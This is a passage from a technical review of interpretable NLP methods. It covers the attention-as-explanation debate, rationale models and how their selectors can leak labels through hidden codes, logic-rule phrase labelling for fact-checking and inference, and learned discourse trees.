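With β = 2, a word scored 0.9 gets nine times the weight of a word scored 0.3, instead of three times. In the same excerpt, "may" and "seems" stayed at 0.99 and most of the other words fell below 0.1, although "not" was still at 0.94. The gain was smaller on learners' essays, where F1 rose from 32.16 to 33.31 and the ranking score from 48.90 to 53.91. Bujel and colleagues chose β partly by how well the model labelled words in development data, so the method did make some small use of word labels.

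Word F1 rose from 8 to 67 while sentence F1 moved by one point, so a classifier's accuracy on sentences is almost no guide to the quality of its word labels. Sharper attention doesn't make the labels local, because the vector for a word such as "may" can still contain information from anywhere in the sentence. Bujel and colleagues say they measure plausibility and leave open whether the labels are faithful.

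### The dispute over attention

Since Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), researchers have disagreed about whether attention weights explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace trained recurrent classifiers with attention and compared the weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the output. The correlation was mostly weak. They then randomly shuffled the weights among the words of a text without altering the rest of the network, and on many datasets the output barely changed. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but kept the output nearly the same, and they usually found some. In their opening example, a negative film review, the new weights emphasise entirely different words, but the prediction is effectively unchanged.

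This can happen when the recurrent network spreads the information behind its prediction over the whole sentence. Suppose the vectors of three words would lead to probabilities of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42 on their own. If the last step is linear, every possible set of attention weights gives a probability between 0.40 and 0.42, so a display of the weights could highlight any of the three words with almost no change in the prediction.

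In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had fitted the alternative weights to each text separately, with the rest of the network frozen, so no trained model had produced them. They also replaced the learned weights with equal ones and found that the classifier performed just as well on some of the datasets. The learned weights contributed little on those datasets, so shuffling them could hardly affect the predictions.

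They then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This was harder than fitting weights to single texts, and how far the weights could move depended on the dataset. To test whether the original weights were useful, they transferred the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The original weights generally helped this network more than equal weights or its own learned weights did, and those from the imitating networks usually helped less.

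The two sets of results are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction is often consistent with many sets of weights, so presenting one set as *the* explanation overstates what it shows. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights a network learns are not arbitrary and reflect which words matter for the task. But a word can matter for the task without having caused a particular prediction, and we can't tell whether it did by transferring the weights to another network.

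### Passing on only part of the text

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, all four of them (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) call it misleading to present attention over such context-dependent vectors as a heatmap of the words. Their system, FRESH, avoids the problem by removing most of the words before the final classifier runs.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed the idea in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). A *selector* marks each word of the text with 1 or 0, and a *predictor* receives only the words marked 1. These words are the *rationale*, the part of the input on which the prediction is based. MIL-BERT uses a related design to choose excerpts. Training minimises the prediction error plus two penalties, one for the number of selected words and one for each switch between selected and unselected words. Selecting three neighbouring words in the middle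 of a sentence requires two switches, while selecting three scattered ones requires six, so the rationale tends to be a readable phrase.

Training the two parts together is difficult because each word is either selected or not, so the selection step has no gradient for training to follow. Lei and colleagues sampled selections at random and reinforced those that led to good predictions. When Jain and colleagues reran this method on sentences from film reviews, F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random seed.

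FRESH selects words and classifies the text in separate steps. A first model trains on full texts in the usual way. Its attention weights or gradients give every word an importance score, and a simple rule keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed share of the text. A new classifier then trains only on these extracts. The scores don't need to explain the first model faithfully, because the new classifier makes the prediction.

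The table shows F1 on the documents for the best version of each system.

| Data (share of text kept) | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Abstracts of clinical trials (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Whole film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

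On whole film reviews, FRESH loses one point after discarding 70 percent of the text. Jain and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to classify reviews from extracts. The workers were right in 92 percent of cases with continuous passages from FRESH and in 84 percent with random passages of the same length. Film reviews are repetitive, so good predictions from an extract are only weak evidence that the selector found the important part.

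Unlike attention, this design guarantees that the unselected words didn't directly influence the predictor's computation, because the predictor had no access to them. At the level of the passage, this also solves the problem of embeddings that contain information from the whole document. But the selector processes the whole document, and every word can influence which words it selects. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't readily explain why it selected a particular rationale or how the predictor uses it.

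### One word for yes, two for no

This gap is large enough for the whole decision to pass through. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a selector that contains an ordinary classifier. It classifies the full text first. If the result is positive, it passes on the first word, and if the result is negative, it passes on the first two. Applied to restaurant reviews, the system would work like this:

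| Review | Selector's hidden verdict | Rationale | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dumplings were superb. But we waited an hour for a table. Our waiter was new. The bill was wrong. | unfavourable | The dumplings | unfavourable |
| The bill came with free biscuits. We loved them. | favourable | The | favourable |

During training, the predictor receives extracts of one or two words with the correct labels, and it soon learns to predict the label from the number of words. It is then exactly as accurate as the hidden classifier. The guarantee still holds, since the predictor received only "The dumplings". But replacing "dumplings" with any other word would not change the prediction, as long as the selector still passes on two words. Rewriting the complaints about the wait and the bill would change it, although neither complaint is in the rationale.

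A restaurant owner would notice that something was wrong with this rationale. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe a selector that hides its verdict better. It passes on the three most positive words if the verdict is positive and the three most negative if it is negative. The owner would see a list of complaints next to an unfavourable verdict and have no reason to doubt that the complaints led to it, although the verdict determined which words were selected.

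Jacovi and Goldberg give an example in which the explanation hides a bias against a country. A reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews, and then passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor also classifies the review as negative, so the error looks like an innocent misreading of "disappointed", but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction.

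They call an explanation a *Trojan explanation* if it carries information in a way its users would not expect. The position of the selected words, their number, and the punctuation among them can all serve as a code. To find out whether real systems produce such signals, they trained a separate network to predict the classifier's decision from the pattern of selected positions, without the words. For Lei and colleagues' method, this network was right for 69 percent of IMDB film reviews (guessing gives 50 percent) and 41 percent of news articles (guessing gives 25 percent). For FRESH, the figures were 54 and 35 percent. In another test, counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the selected text predicted the decision better than the same counts in the full text.

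Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this test, being a probe, doesn't prove that the predictor uses the signal. A selector that only picks out relevant text would also produce the signal if, for example, unhappy reviewers tended to put their complaints at the end.

### Why joint training rewards the code

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that ordinary training can favour such a code even when nobody designs it. Their result covers systems that train the selector and predictor together and penalise long selections. If the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many input features (words or pixels) as classes, the best possible solution selects at most one feature per input. The selector identifies the class and passes the predictor the feature whose position stands for it. In a twenty-word review, the position of a single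 selected word can distinguish twenty classes, whatever the word is.

The existing method L2X came close to this on images of handwritten digits. Its selector passed one of the 784 pixels in each image to its predictor, which named the right digit in 96.0 percent of cases. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to an independent network that had never trained with the selector, it was right in 11.4 percent of cases, about the same as guessing among the ten digits.

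They also prove that joint training can produce explanations that omit a feature affecting every prediction. In their medical example, the level of troponin, a sign of heart damage, determines whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's survival. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to pass to the predictor. The predictor learns one rule for each image, and troponin never appears in the explanation.

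Zheng and colleagues tested how well people can follow what a selector does. They trained two rationale models on film-review sentences, replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "piece" with "slice", and kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 34 percent of cases for the more accurate model and 23 percent for the other. In the more accurate model, over 70 percent of the changes affected a word other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, and guessing would give about 40. This suggests that users would be unlikely to notice if a model used a code, although the experiment does not show that these models did.

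### Remedies that break the code

Fixing the number of selected words, as FRESH does by keeping a set share of each text, prevents that number from encoding the predicted label. The positions of the selected words can still reveal it. FRESH's extraction rule is not trained together with the predictor, so training does not reward it for encoding the label, but its scores come from a model that has classified the full text. If the positions happen to reflect that model's prediction, the predictor can learn to use them.

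Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on inputs with features blanked out at random. Each feature is equally likely to be kept or blanked out, regardless of the input. The pattern of blanks is therefore unrelated to the label, and the predictor has to learn what the remaining features themselves indicate. The selector then trains to find a small set of features from which this predictor gets the right answer. A selector that passed on "The" for favourable reviews and "The dumplings" for unfavourable ones would gain nothing, because the predictor has not learned to infer the label from which words are kept.

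EVAL-X, the independent network from the digit experiment, was trained on random selections in the same way and used to check the results. REAL-X's accuracy on digits was 93.8 percent with its own predictor and 86.7 percent with EVAL-X, a far smaller drop than for L2X. Two radiologists compared four methods' explanations of chest X-rays and nearly always ranked REAL-X first, though this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

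REAL-X stops the selector from passing on its verdict through an arbitrary code, but the selector can still do so through words used in their ordinary sense. Suppose the predictor has learned correctly what "superb" and "wrong" usually indicate. A selector that has classified the two-star review from its full text can pass on "wrong" if its verdict is unfavourable, or "superb" if it is favourable. The predictor interprets either word correctly and so repeats the selector's verdict.

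*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives direct evidence of this from film reviews. It constructs explanations from words associated with the label that a model has already predicted, using no other information about how the model works. With ten words per review, these explanations reached an accuracy of up to 83.7 percent under EVAL-X, and the check did not flag them as a code.

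Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, state that to avoid the problem, a selector must make the probability of each selection depend only on the values of the features in that selection. If two reviews both contain "wrong" as their twelfth word, the selector must be equally likely to select only that word in both, whatever other words the reviews contain. To test existing methods, they created a task with ten yes-or-no features and calculated the best accuracy that any selector could reach under this condition. L2X, REAL-X and two other methods exceeded that accuracy, which is possible only if their selections carried extra information.

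### Hide&Seek and random replacement

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) nevertheless lists REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as leakage. *Hide&Seek* deals with information encoded in the pattern of blanks, while Oosterhuis and colleagues count any influence of unselected features on the selection.

Hide&Seek trains selector and predictor together but leaves no blanks. It mixes each unselected feature with a random value of the same feature from the training data:

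zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

Here xⱼ is the true value, x̂ⱼ is the random value, and the selector sets mⱼ to a number between 0 and 1. The predictor receives the true value when mⱼ = 1 and only the random value when mⱼ = 0. If the random values are realistic enough, the predictor can't detect which features the selector has replaced, so the selector can't pass it information through the pattern of replacements.

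The main experiments use artificial data with eleven features, in which the sign of the eleventh determines which of the others matter. When a method replaces unselected features with zero, the zero can come to mean "negative", so the selector can leave out the eleventh feature whenever it is negative. This should hide the feature in half of all cases. Consistent with this, INVASE, another jointly trained method, identified the feature as important about 51 percent of the time, and L2X about 58 percent. Hide&Seek and REAL-X both had a median of 100 percent. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train and run, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

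The results were weaker on credit-card customer data, which was strongly correlated and had labels generated by similar rules. When one feature determined which others mattered, Hide&Seek still had the best overall scores, but between 28 and 39 percent of the features it selected were irrelevant. On one of the simpler rules it found 67 percent of the relevant features, while INVASE found all of them.

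Ellinson and colleagues say that the version they used only makes the code harder to learn. It draws each replacement value independently, so a predictor that has learned how features normally go together could recognise the replaced values. They found no sign of this in their experiments, but none of these used text, where it would probably be easier. Replacing two words of "The dumplings were superb" with random ones might give "The parking were Tuesday", and a language model would easily spot the substitutes.

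For a strict guarantee, the paper would draw replacements that fit the selected features. Even this seems to fall short when the selector has access to the whole input. Suppose every review came with a coin toss, half of all reviews were favourable, and heads stood for "favourable". The selector keeps the toss if it matches the selector's hidden prediction and otherwise replaces it with a fresh toss, so the result matches the prediction 75 percent of the time. The predictor can't detect the replacement, because the result looks like any other coin toss, but it can still use the coin to predict the label.

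### Remedies that change the order of decisions

Oosterhuis and colleagues offer a method that removes the code by construction. Their selector, SUWR, picks its first feature without seeing any of the input, then uses that feature's value to decide whether to stop and, if not, which feature to pick next. It can't undo a choice. To use the one-or-two-word code, it would have to decide whether to reveal "dumplings" after seeing only "The", which contains no information about the wait or the bill.

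On the artificial data with eleven features, SUWR always selected the feature that determines which others matter, and it predicted better than the four methods it was compared with. It could also recognise a picture of trousers from two small patches. But all the tests used numerical data or images, where the same position means roughly the same thing in every input. SUWR chooses its first feature without seeing any of the input, which is more awkward for text because the seventh word of a review could be anything. A SUWR selector for reviews might therefore have to reveal many useless words before it found a complaint.

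Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose *predict-select-verify*, in which the classifier first makes its prediction from the full text. A selector then looks for a passage that leads the same classifier to the same prediction, and the system checks that it does. Because the classifier has already decided, the passage can't carry a code that affects the decision, and selecting it doesn't reduce accuracy.

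Zheng and colleagues object that the check runs the classifier on texts with most of the words missing, where its output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg try to prevent this by including randomly shortened texts in the training. However, their scheme gives up the claim that made rationales attractive, which is that the verdict comes from the selected passage. The passage is enough to produce the same verdict, but the classifier may have used other words to produce it.

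## Phrase labels combined by logical rules

A rationale shows which words a classifier received, but not how it classified each one. In fact-checking, a classifier could label every phrase and derive the verdict by a fixed logical rule, because a claim is false if any part of it is false. *LOREN* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2020) presents a system built on this idea. The system takes a claim and some evidence sentences from Wikipedia, and labels the claim as supported, refuted or unknown (when the evidence doesn't settle it). It also gives one of these labels to each phrase, so that a user can find the part that needs correcting. The phrase labels are latent because FEVER, the collection of about 145,000 claims used for training, has labels only for whole claims.

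### Hard rules and soft formulas

LOREN combines the phrase labels by three rules:

- The claim is refuted if at least one phrase is refuted.
- The claim is supported if every phrase is supported.
- The claim is unknown if no phrase is refuted and at least one is unknown.

Training works by small adjustments, so it needs a softer version in which a slight change to one phrase's probability slightly changes the result. Let sᵢ be the probability that phrase i is supported and rᵢ the probability that it is refuted. LOREN treats the phrases as independent and computes

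P(supported) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

P(refuted) = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

P(unknown) = 1 − P(supported) − P(refuted)

The product in the second formula is the probability that no phrase is refuted. In an invented example, the claim is "The Golden Spoon serves noodles" and the evidence is "The Golden Spoon is a restaurant in Leeds. It serves only pizza."

| Phrase | Supported | Refuted | Unknown |
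|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Spoon | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| serves | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| noodles | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The claim is supported with probability 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.09. It is refuted with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.15, or about 0.86, which leaves about 0.05 for unknown. The hard rules also give "refuted", because that is the most likely label for "noodles".

The hard rules and the soft formulas can give different results, because uncertainty about each phrase accumulates in the soft version. Suppose a claim has five phrases, each supported with probability 0.8 and refuted with probability 0.2. The claim is supported under the hard rules, but the soft formulas give a probability of 0.33 that it is supported and 0.67 that it is refuted.

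*Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses formulas that are less sensitive to the number of phrases. Its task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). These classes correspond to supported, refuted and unknown. The contradiction score is the highest contradiction probability of any phrase. The entailment score is the geometric mean of the phrases' entailment probabilities, meaning the nth root of their product. The neutral score is the highest neutral probability multiplied by one minus the contradiction score. The system then divides each score by the sum of all three. With these formulas, the five-phrase claim is supported with probability 0.8, and the claim about noodles is refuted with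 probability 0.65 instead of 0.86. The same phrase labels can therefore lead to different verdicts under different formulas, so a full explanation has to include the formula.

### How LOREN reaches a verdict

LOREN does not simply apply its formulas to the phrase labels and output the result. To label "noodles", it first generates a question such as "What does the Golden Spoon serve?" and a copy of the claim with the phrase left blank. A reading-comprehension model finds an answer in the evidence, and LOREN fills the blank with it, giving "The Golden Spoon serves pizza". An encoder turns this sentence and the original claim into a *local vector* for the phrase. It also turns the claim and all the evidence into a single *global vector*.

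A small label network computes each phrase's label from the phrase's local vector, the global vector and the verdict on the whole claim. A small verdict network computes that verdict from the phrase labels, the global vector and a weighted sum of the local vectors.

Each network takes the other's output as input, so LOREN starts with random phrase labels and alternates between the networks until the results stop changing, usually after two or three rounds. The first verdict is therefore made before any meaningful phrase labels exist, and the first meaningful labels already depend on it. The global vector is a side path around the labels, and the labels also receive information from the prediction they are supposed to explain.

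During training, the label network receives the true verdict instead of a predicted one. The loss has two parts:

L = (1 − λ) × L_var + λ × L_logic

The first part rewards correct verdicts and keeps the phrase labels close to a prior, a starting guess that normally comes from an existing natural language inference model. The second part, the logic loss, measures how much the verdict network's probabilities differ from those the soft formulas derive from the phrase labels. The standard setting is λ = 0.5.

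### Copying the verdict onto every phrase

Chen and colleagues describe the phrase labels as faithful, citing as evidence that the combined labels match the final verdict in over 96 percent of cases. They also trained versions without the logic loss and with a uniform prior, which treats all three labels as equally likely for every phrase. All figures in the table are percentages, and the combined labels use the soft formulas. The last column gives the F1 score for finding the false phrases in 100 refuted claims that Chen and colleagues labelled by hand.

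| Version | Accuracy of verdict | Accuracy of combined labels | Agreement | F1 for false phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.14 | 79.66 | 96.11 | 74.3 |
| No logic loss | 81.10 | 51.92 | 53.90 | – |
| Uniform prior | 80.85 | 80.74 | 97.08 | 46.1 |

Removing the logic loss nearly halves agreement but leaves verdict accuracy unchanged. LOREN can evidently reach the right verdict without phrase labels that have their intended meaning. This alone doesn't show that the standard version doesn't use its labels, since training with a different loss produces a different model.

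The uniform prior result is stronger evidence against agreement as a measure. This version gives every phrase in a claim the same label, so users can't tell from the labels which phrase is wrong, yet its agreement is slightly higher than the standard version's.

A system that decided the verdict by some other means and copied it onto every phrase would score 100 percent under the hard rules. When every phrase has the same label, whether supported, refuted or unknown, the rules give the claim that label too, since one refuted phrase is enough to refute a claim and the other two labels apply when all the phrases share them. For the claim about noodles, such a system would also label "The Golden Spoon" and "serves" as refuted, even though nothing is wrong with either.

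Copying also works with the soft formulas when the verdict is confident. If three phrases are each supported with probability 0.9 and refuted with probability 0.05, the claim is supported with probability 0.73. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.3, the claim is refuted with probability 0.66, so the combined labels no longer match the copied verdict. Such cases may account for some of the missing three percent.

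The hand-labelled claims had 1.26 false phrases on average, and FEVER claims have about 3.3 phrases. Labelling every phrase as refuted would therefore find all the false phrases, but only about 38 percent of the flagged phrases would be false. The version with the uniform prior found 78.8 percent of the false phrases with a precision of 34.1 percent. Copying the claim's verdict to every phrase would give roughly the same result if the verdict was right for about four in five of these claims.

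Chen and colleagues also produced copying in the standard version by masking the answers that LOREN inserts into the claim, which removed the phrase-specific evidence from the local vectors. With every answer masked, all the phrases in a claim got the same label and precision fell to 36.0 percent. Verdict accuracy barely dropped, so the side path was enough to produce most of the verdicts. They attribute the small drop partly to the evidence text, which already contains the answers.

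### The case for LOREN's labels

The standard version finds false phrases fairly well, and its labels are much better than its starting labels. When Chen and colleagues used the existing inference model directly and combined its phrase labels with the same formulas, the verdict was right for only 53.41 percent of claims, compared with 79.66 percent after LOREN's training. A different prior, which used LOREN's own attention weights to mark one or two phrases per claim as refuted, also worked, with an F1 of 71.4. The logic loss requires the labels to combine into the right verdict, and a useful prior and phrase-specific evidence together seem to determine which phrase is labeled as refuted.

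Their argument for faithfulness is that the logic loss applies to both the verdict network and the label network, so whenever the verdict differs from what the phrase labels imply, training pushes the verdict towards the labels. On this view, agreement is high because the verdict network has learned to follow the labels.

That may be partly true, but the training data do little to make the network rely on the labels rather than the text. The label network receives the true verdict during training, so its labels will usually imply that verdict. The verdict network can then satisfy the logic loss by predicting the true verdict from the global vector, which the other part of the loss already rewards. Relying on the labels would lead to a different result only where they conflict with the text, which should be rare in training. Changing a phrase label by hand would create such a conflict, but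 no experiment in the paper does this.

The global vector could still determine the answer through the labels even if a developer replaced the verdict network's final answer with the combined labels, which would lower accuracy by only 1.5 points. The rules would then determine the output, but the labels they combine would still come from a network that takes the predicted verdict as input.

### Rules that determine the output

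To close both routes, a designer must both let the rules produce the prediction and limit the information that goes into each label. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) does this for natural language inference. In the paper's example, the premise describes a man in a black wetsuit walking out of the water, and the hypothesis adds that he is carrying a surfboard. The paper's system, SLR-NLI, splits the hypothesis into spans at its noun phrases. "A man", "in a wetsuit" and "walks out of the water" all follow from the premise, but "carrying a surfboard" is neutral, so the hypothesis is neutral.

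For each span, the pretrained language model BERT receives the whole premise and that span, with the rest of the hypothesis masked. One detector scores the span for contradiction and another scores it for neutrality, using the same kind of attention score as Rei and Søgaard's word labels. A span counts as contradictory or neutral if the relevant score is above 0.5. The prediction is contradiction if any span is contradictory, neutral if none is contradictory but at least one is neutral, and entailment otherwise.

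Training uses the same logic in reverse. An entailed hypothesis should have no contradictory or neutral spans, so the highest score from each detector should be close to 0. A neutral hypothesis should have at least one neutral span and no contradictory ones. A contradictory hypothesis should have at least one contradictory span but may also have neutral ones, so these examples don't train the neutral detector. During training, another component combines all the spans into a sentence-level prediction, which improves the span labels. SLR-NLI discards this component afterwards.

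As a result, the prediction can't change unless a span label changes. The masking also makes it difficult for the model to give every span the label it predicts for the whole sentence, because the network scores "a man" without access to the word "surfboard". But SLR-NLI also scores longer spans made from neighbouring ones, such as "walks out of the water carrying a surfboard", and the trained model tended to rely on these. Hiding all the longer spans in 10 percent of training examples raised the accuracy of the span labels from 84.75 to 87.91 percent, measured against words that people had highlighted, but didn't improve the sentence predictions.

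Wu and colleagues' system lacks this protection. Its formulas also determine the output, but each phrase's embedding includes features computed from the whole sentence. Wu and colleagues found these features important for predicting the sentence's label, but the features also let a phrase label carry information about the rest of the sentence.

SLR-NLI's guarantee came with little loss of accuracy. On SNLI, a large collection of short sentence pairs based on image captions, it was right in 90.33 percent of cases, compared with 90.77 percent for ordinary BERT and 84.53 percent for Wu and colleagues' earlier system. However, SNLI is a weak test of combining labels. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) used a language model to split 9,824 of its hypotheses into separate facts, and 89.2 percent contained only one. Researchers can also apply such rules to models that don't use them. *NLI under the Microscope*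 (2025), for example, compares language models' labels for a hypothesis with their labels for its parts. This comparison measures consistency, and a model could do well on it by copying, just as easily as on LOREN's agreement score.

### Labels that are used but wrong

As in any strict chain, the labels can still be wrong. Stacey and colleagues point out that a span label can rest on a crude association between a word and a class. Their model labelled "a man" as entailed by a premise about a tattooed basketball player, although the premise didn't mention the player's gender.

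The follow-up system illustrates the problem better because its rules seem to cause some of the errors. In *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-3 splits the premise into a list of facts, and a smaller model called FGLR compares each fact with the whole hypothesis. If any fact contradicts the hypothesis, the system predicts contradiction. If none does but at least one implies the hypothesis, it predicts entailment. Otherwise it predicts neutral.

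A single fact therefore has to imply the whole hypothesis. Suppose the facts are "The Golden Spoon is in Leeds" and "Leeds is in Yorkshire", and the hypothesis is "The Golden Spoon is in Yorkshire". The hypothesis follows from the two facts together but from neither alone. The correct document label is still entailment, so training pushes the model to wrongly label one of the facts as implying the hypothesis.

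This appears to happen often. Stacey and colleagues reviewed 100 examples and found that in 21 percent of them, no single fact implied the hypothesis. The share rose to 46 percent when they left out an extra fact that GPT-3 generates using the hypothesis. Training did not include these extra facts. When people checked individual facts, only 24 percent of those that FGLR had labelled as implying the hypothesis did so. Its F1 score for this label was 0.36, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary inference model applied to the same facts. Yet when neither model had the extra facts, FGLR's overall predictions were more accurate, at 58.4 percent compared with 54.9 percent. It was better at telling contradictory facts from neutral ones.

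Adding the extra fact at test time raised FGLR's accuracy to 60.7 percent, above the 58.5 percent of the unrestricted model it was based on. But GPT-3 generates this fact with access to both texts, so the wording can reflect GPT-3's own prediction about the hypothesis, much as the words a selector picks can reveal its prediction. The guarantee covers only the steps after the list of facts is complete.

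*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) offers a similar guarantee for fact-checking. The system writes a sequence of steps, each pairing a span of the claim with a span of the evidence and naming the relation between them, such as "equivalent" or "mutually exclusive". A fixed procedure turns these relations into a verdict, and Krishna and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction. Using LOREN's method of finding evidence, ProoFVer reached 79.25 percent accuracy on FEVER's test set, compared with LOREN's 76.42 percent.

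In *QA-NatVer*, Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023) asked people to check the relations that ProoFVer and their own system assigned to pairs of spans for 20 claims. Only 63.4 percent of ProoFVer's relations were correct, compared with 87.8 percent of QA-NatVer's, although QA-NatVer's verdicts were almost ten points less accurate. Even when the two spans were identical, ProoFVer named the wrong relation about 16 percent of the time.

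Aly and colleagues suspect that ProoFVer had learned shortcuts to the verdict. Its design would allow this, because the component that writes the steps receives the whole claim and all the evidence. It could predict "refuted" first and then place a "mutually exclusive" label wherever one will produce that result. The training examples would do little to prevent this, because Krishna and colleagues generated them automatically and kept sequences that led to the known verdict. QA-NatVer predicts each relation from the two spans alone, though it also uses a score for the whole claim to choose between alternative sequences. Removing that score lowered its accuracy from 64.0 to 60.3 percent.

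### A span that can only veto

*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) introduces JEDI, a system designed to avoid calling a large language model for every prediction. JEDI marks facts as spans of the premise instead of writing them out. Unlike LOREN, SLR-NLI and FGLR, it also trains on span labels, which a language model produced by highlighting the relevant passages after receiving the correct answer.

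JEDI first makes a global prediction from the premise and hypothesis. If this is neutral, JEDI outputs neutral without extracting any spans. If it is contradiction, JEDI looks for a span that also contradicts the hypothesis, and outputs neutral if it finds none. Entailment works the same way. The span search can therefore change a contradiction or entailment prediction to neutral, but it can't change a neutral prediction. For example, suppose the premise contains "serves only pizza", the hypothesis is that the restaurant serves noodles, and the global prediction is neutral. JEDI outputs neutral even though that span contradicts the hypothesis.

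Popovič and Färber call the predictions faithfully interpretable because a user can trace each one to a span. This is correct for entailment and contradiction to the extent that the prediction required a matching span. However, the span doesn't explain why the global prediction favoured that class, and a neutral output may have no span behind it.

The table compares the systems with models of similar size that have no local labels. LOREN is compared with a fact-checker that uses the same underlying language model and the same evidence. ANLI is harder than SNLI and has premises of several sentences.

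| System | Test data | Accuracy | Model without local labels | What local labels do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOREN | FEVER | 76.42 | 74.07 | may influence the output |
| SLR-NLI | SNLI | 90.33 | 90.77 | determine the output |
| SLR-NLI | ANLI | 64.1 | 68.1 | determine the output |
| FGLR | ANLI | 67.7 | 68.1 | determine the output |
| JEDI | ANLI | 65.6 | 68.1 | can veto the output |

Strict designs are not always less accurate. FGLR outperforms JEDI, although it needs GPT-3 to do so. Stacey and colleagues also tested a version that splits the premise into sentences instead of using a language model to write facts. This version reached 67.5 percent on ANLI, only 0.6 points below the version with GPT-3, but its explanations are coarser because they use whole sentences.

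JEDI's global prediction alone was right in 68.2 percent of cases, and its spans alone in 59.7 percent. Adding the veto to the global prediction lowered accuracy, and most of the full system's correct predictions seem to depend on the global part.

The spans aren't independent of that part either. JEDI computes each span's label with the same classifier that makes the global prediction, and one of the inputs is the same embedding of both texts. Information about the global prediction could reach the span labels through this embedding, or through the embeddings of the premise's words, because the encoder processes the premise and the hypothesis together. Training somewhat discourages JEDI from copying the global label to every span, since in an entailed example only the relevant spans are labeled "entailment" and the others are neutral. The veto would still do little to constrain the global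 prediction if JEDI learned to pick one suitable span and give it whatever label that prediction required.

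## Discourse trees learned inside a classifier

The local labels discussed so far each describe one part of a text. A classifier can also infer how the parts relate, for example that "The bill was wrong" adds to the complaint about an hour's wait. Linguists call such relations discourse structure. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), a widely used account of it, represents a text as a tree. The tree can be drawn so that every sentence except the root is attached to a sentence that it supports or elaborates. Drawing these trees takes trained experts, and the two hand-annotated collections used in *MEGA RST Discourse Treebanks with Structure and Nuclearity* (Huber and Carenini, 2020) contain only 385 and 176 documents. Some researchers have therefore tried to get classifiers to infer trees from document labels alone.

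### From sentence vectors to a tree

Liu and Lapata (2017), in *Learning Structured Text Representations*, built the best-studied classifier of this kind. As in MILNET, a recurrent network gives each sentence a vector that also reflects its context. The classifier splits this vector into a semantic part eᵢ (75 numbers), which carries content, and a structure part dᵢ (25 numbers), which it uses only to compute the tree. The score for sentence i as the parent of sentence j is

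fᵢⱼ = tanh(P dᵢ) · W tanh(C dⱼ)

where training sets the matrices P, W and C. Another score measures how well each sentence would serve as the root.

The weight of a tree is the product of exp(score) over its root and all its arcs. The tree's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all possible trees. The probability of an arc, aᵢⱼ, is the sum of the probabilities of the trees that contain it.

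Three sentences, about the dumplings, the wait and the bill, can form nine trees. Suppose exp(score) is 4 for the arc from the wait sentence to the bill sentence and 1 for everything else. Three trees contain that arc and have a weight of 4 each, and the other six have a weight of 1, for a total of 18. The arc's probability is 12/18, or 0.67. The wait sentence also becomes the most likely root, with a probability of 0.5, although its root score is no higher than the others'.

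Twenty sentences can form about 5 × 10²⁴ trees, too many to list. The matrix-tree theorem, a result from graph theory, gives the same probabilities from one matrix with a row and a column for each sentence. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of the arcs that could lead to that sentence, and the other entries are the arc weights with a minus sign. The root weights then replace the first row. In the example, the rows are (1, 1, 1), (−1, 2, −4) and (−1, −1, 5). The determinant is 18, the total weight of the nine trees, and the inverse of the matrix yields the arc probabilities. Every step has a gradient, so training on document labels can adjust the scores.

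The classifier then uses the arc probabilities to update the sentence vectors. In the version tested by Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Discourse in Structured Text Representations*, each sentence collects content from its likely children:

cᵢ = aᵢ₁e₁ + … + aᵢₙeₙ

e′ᵢ = tanh(V [eᵢ, cᵢ])

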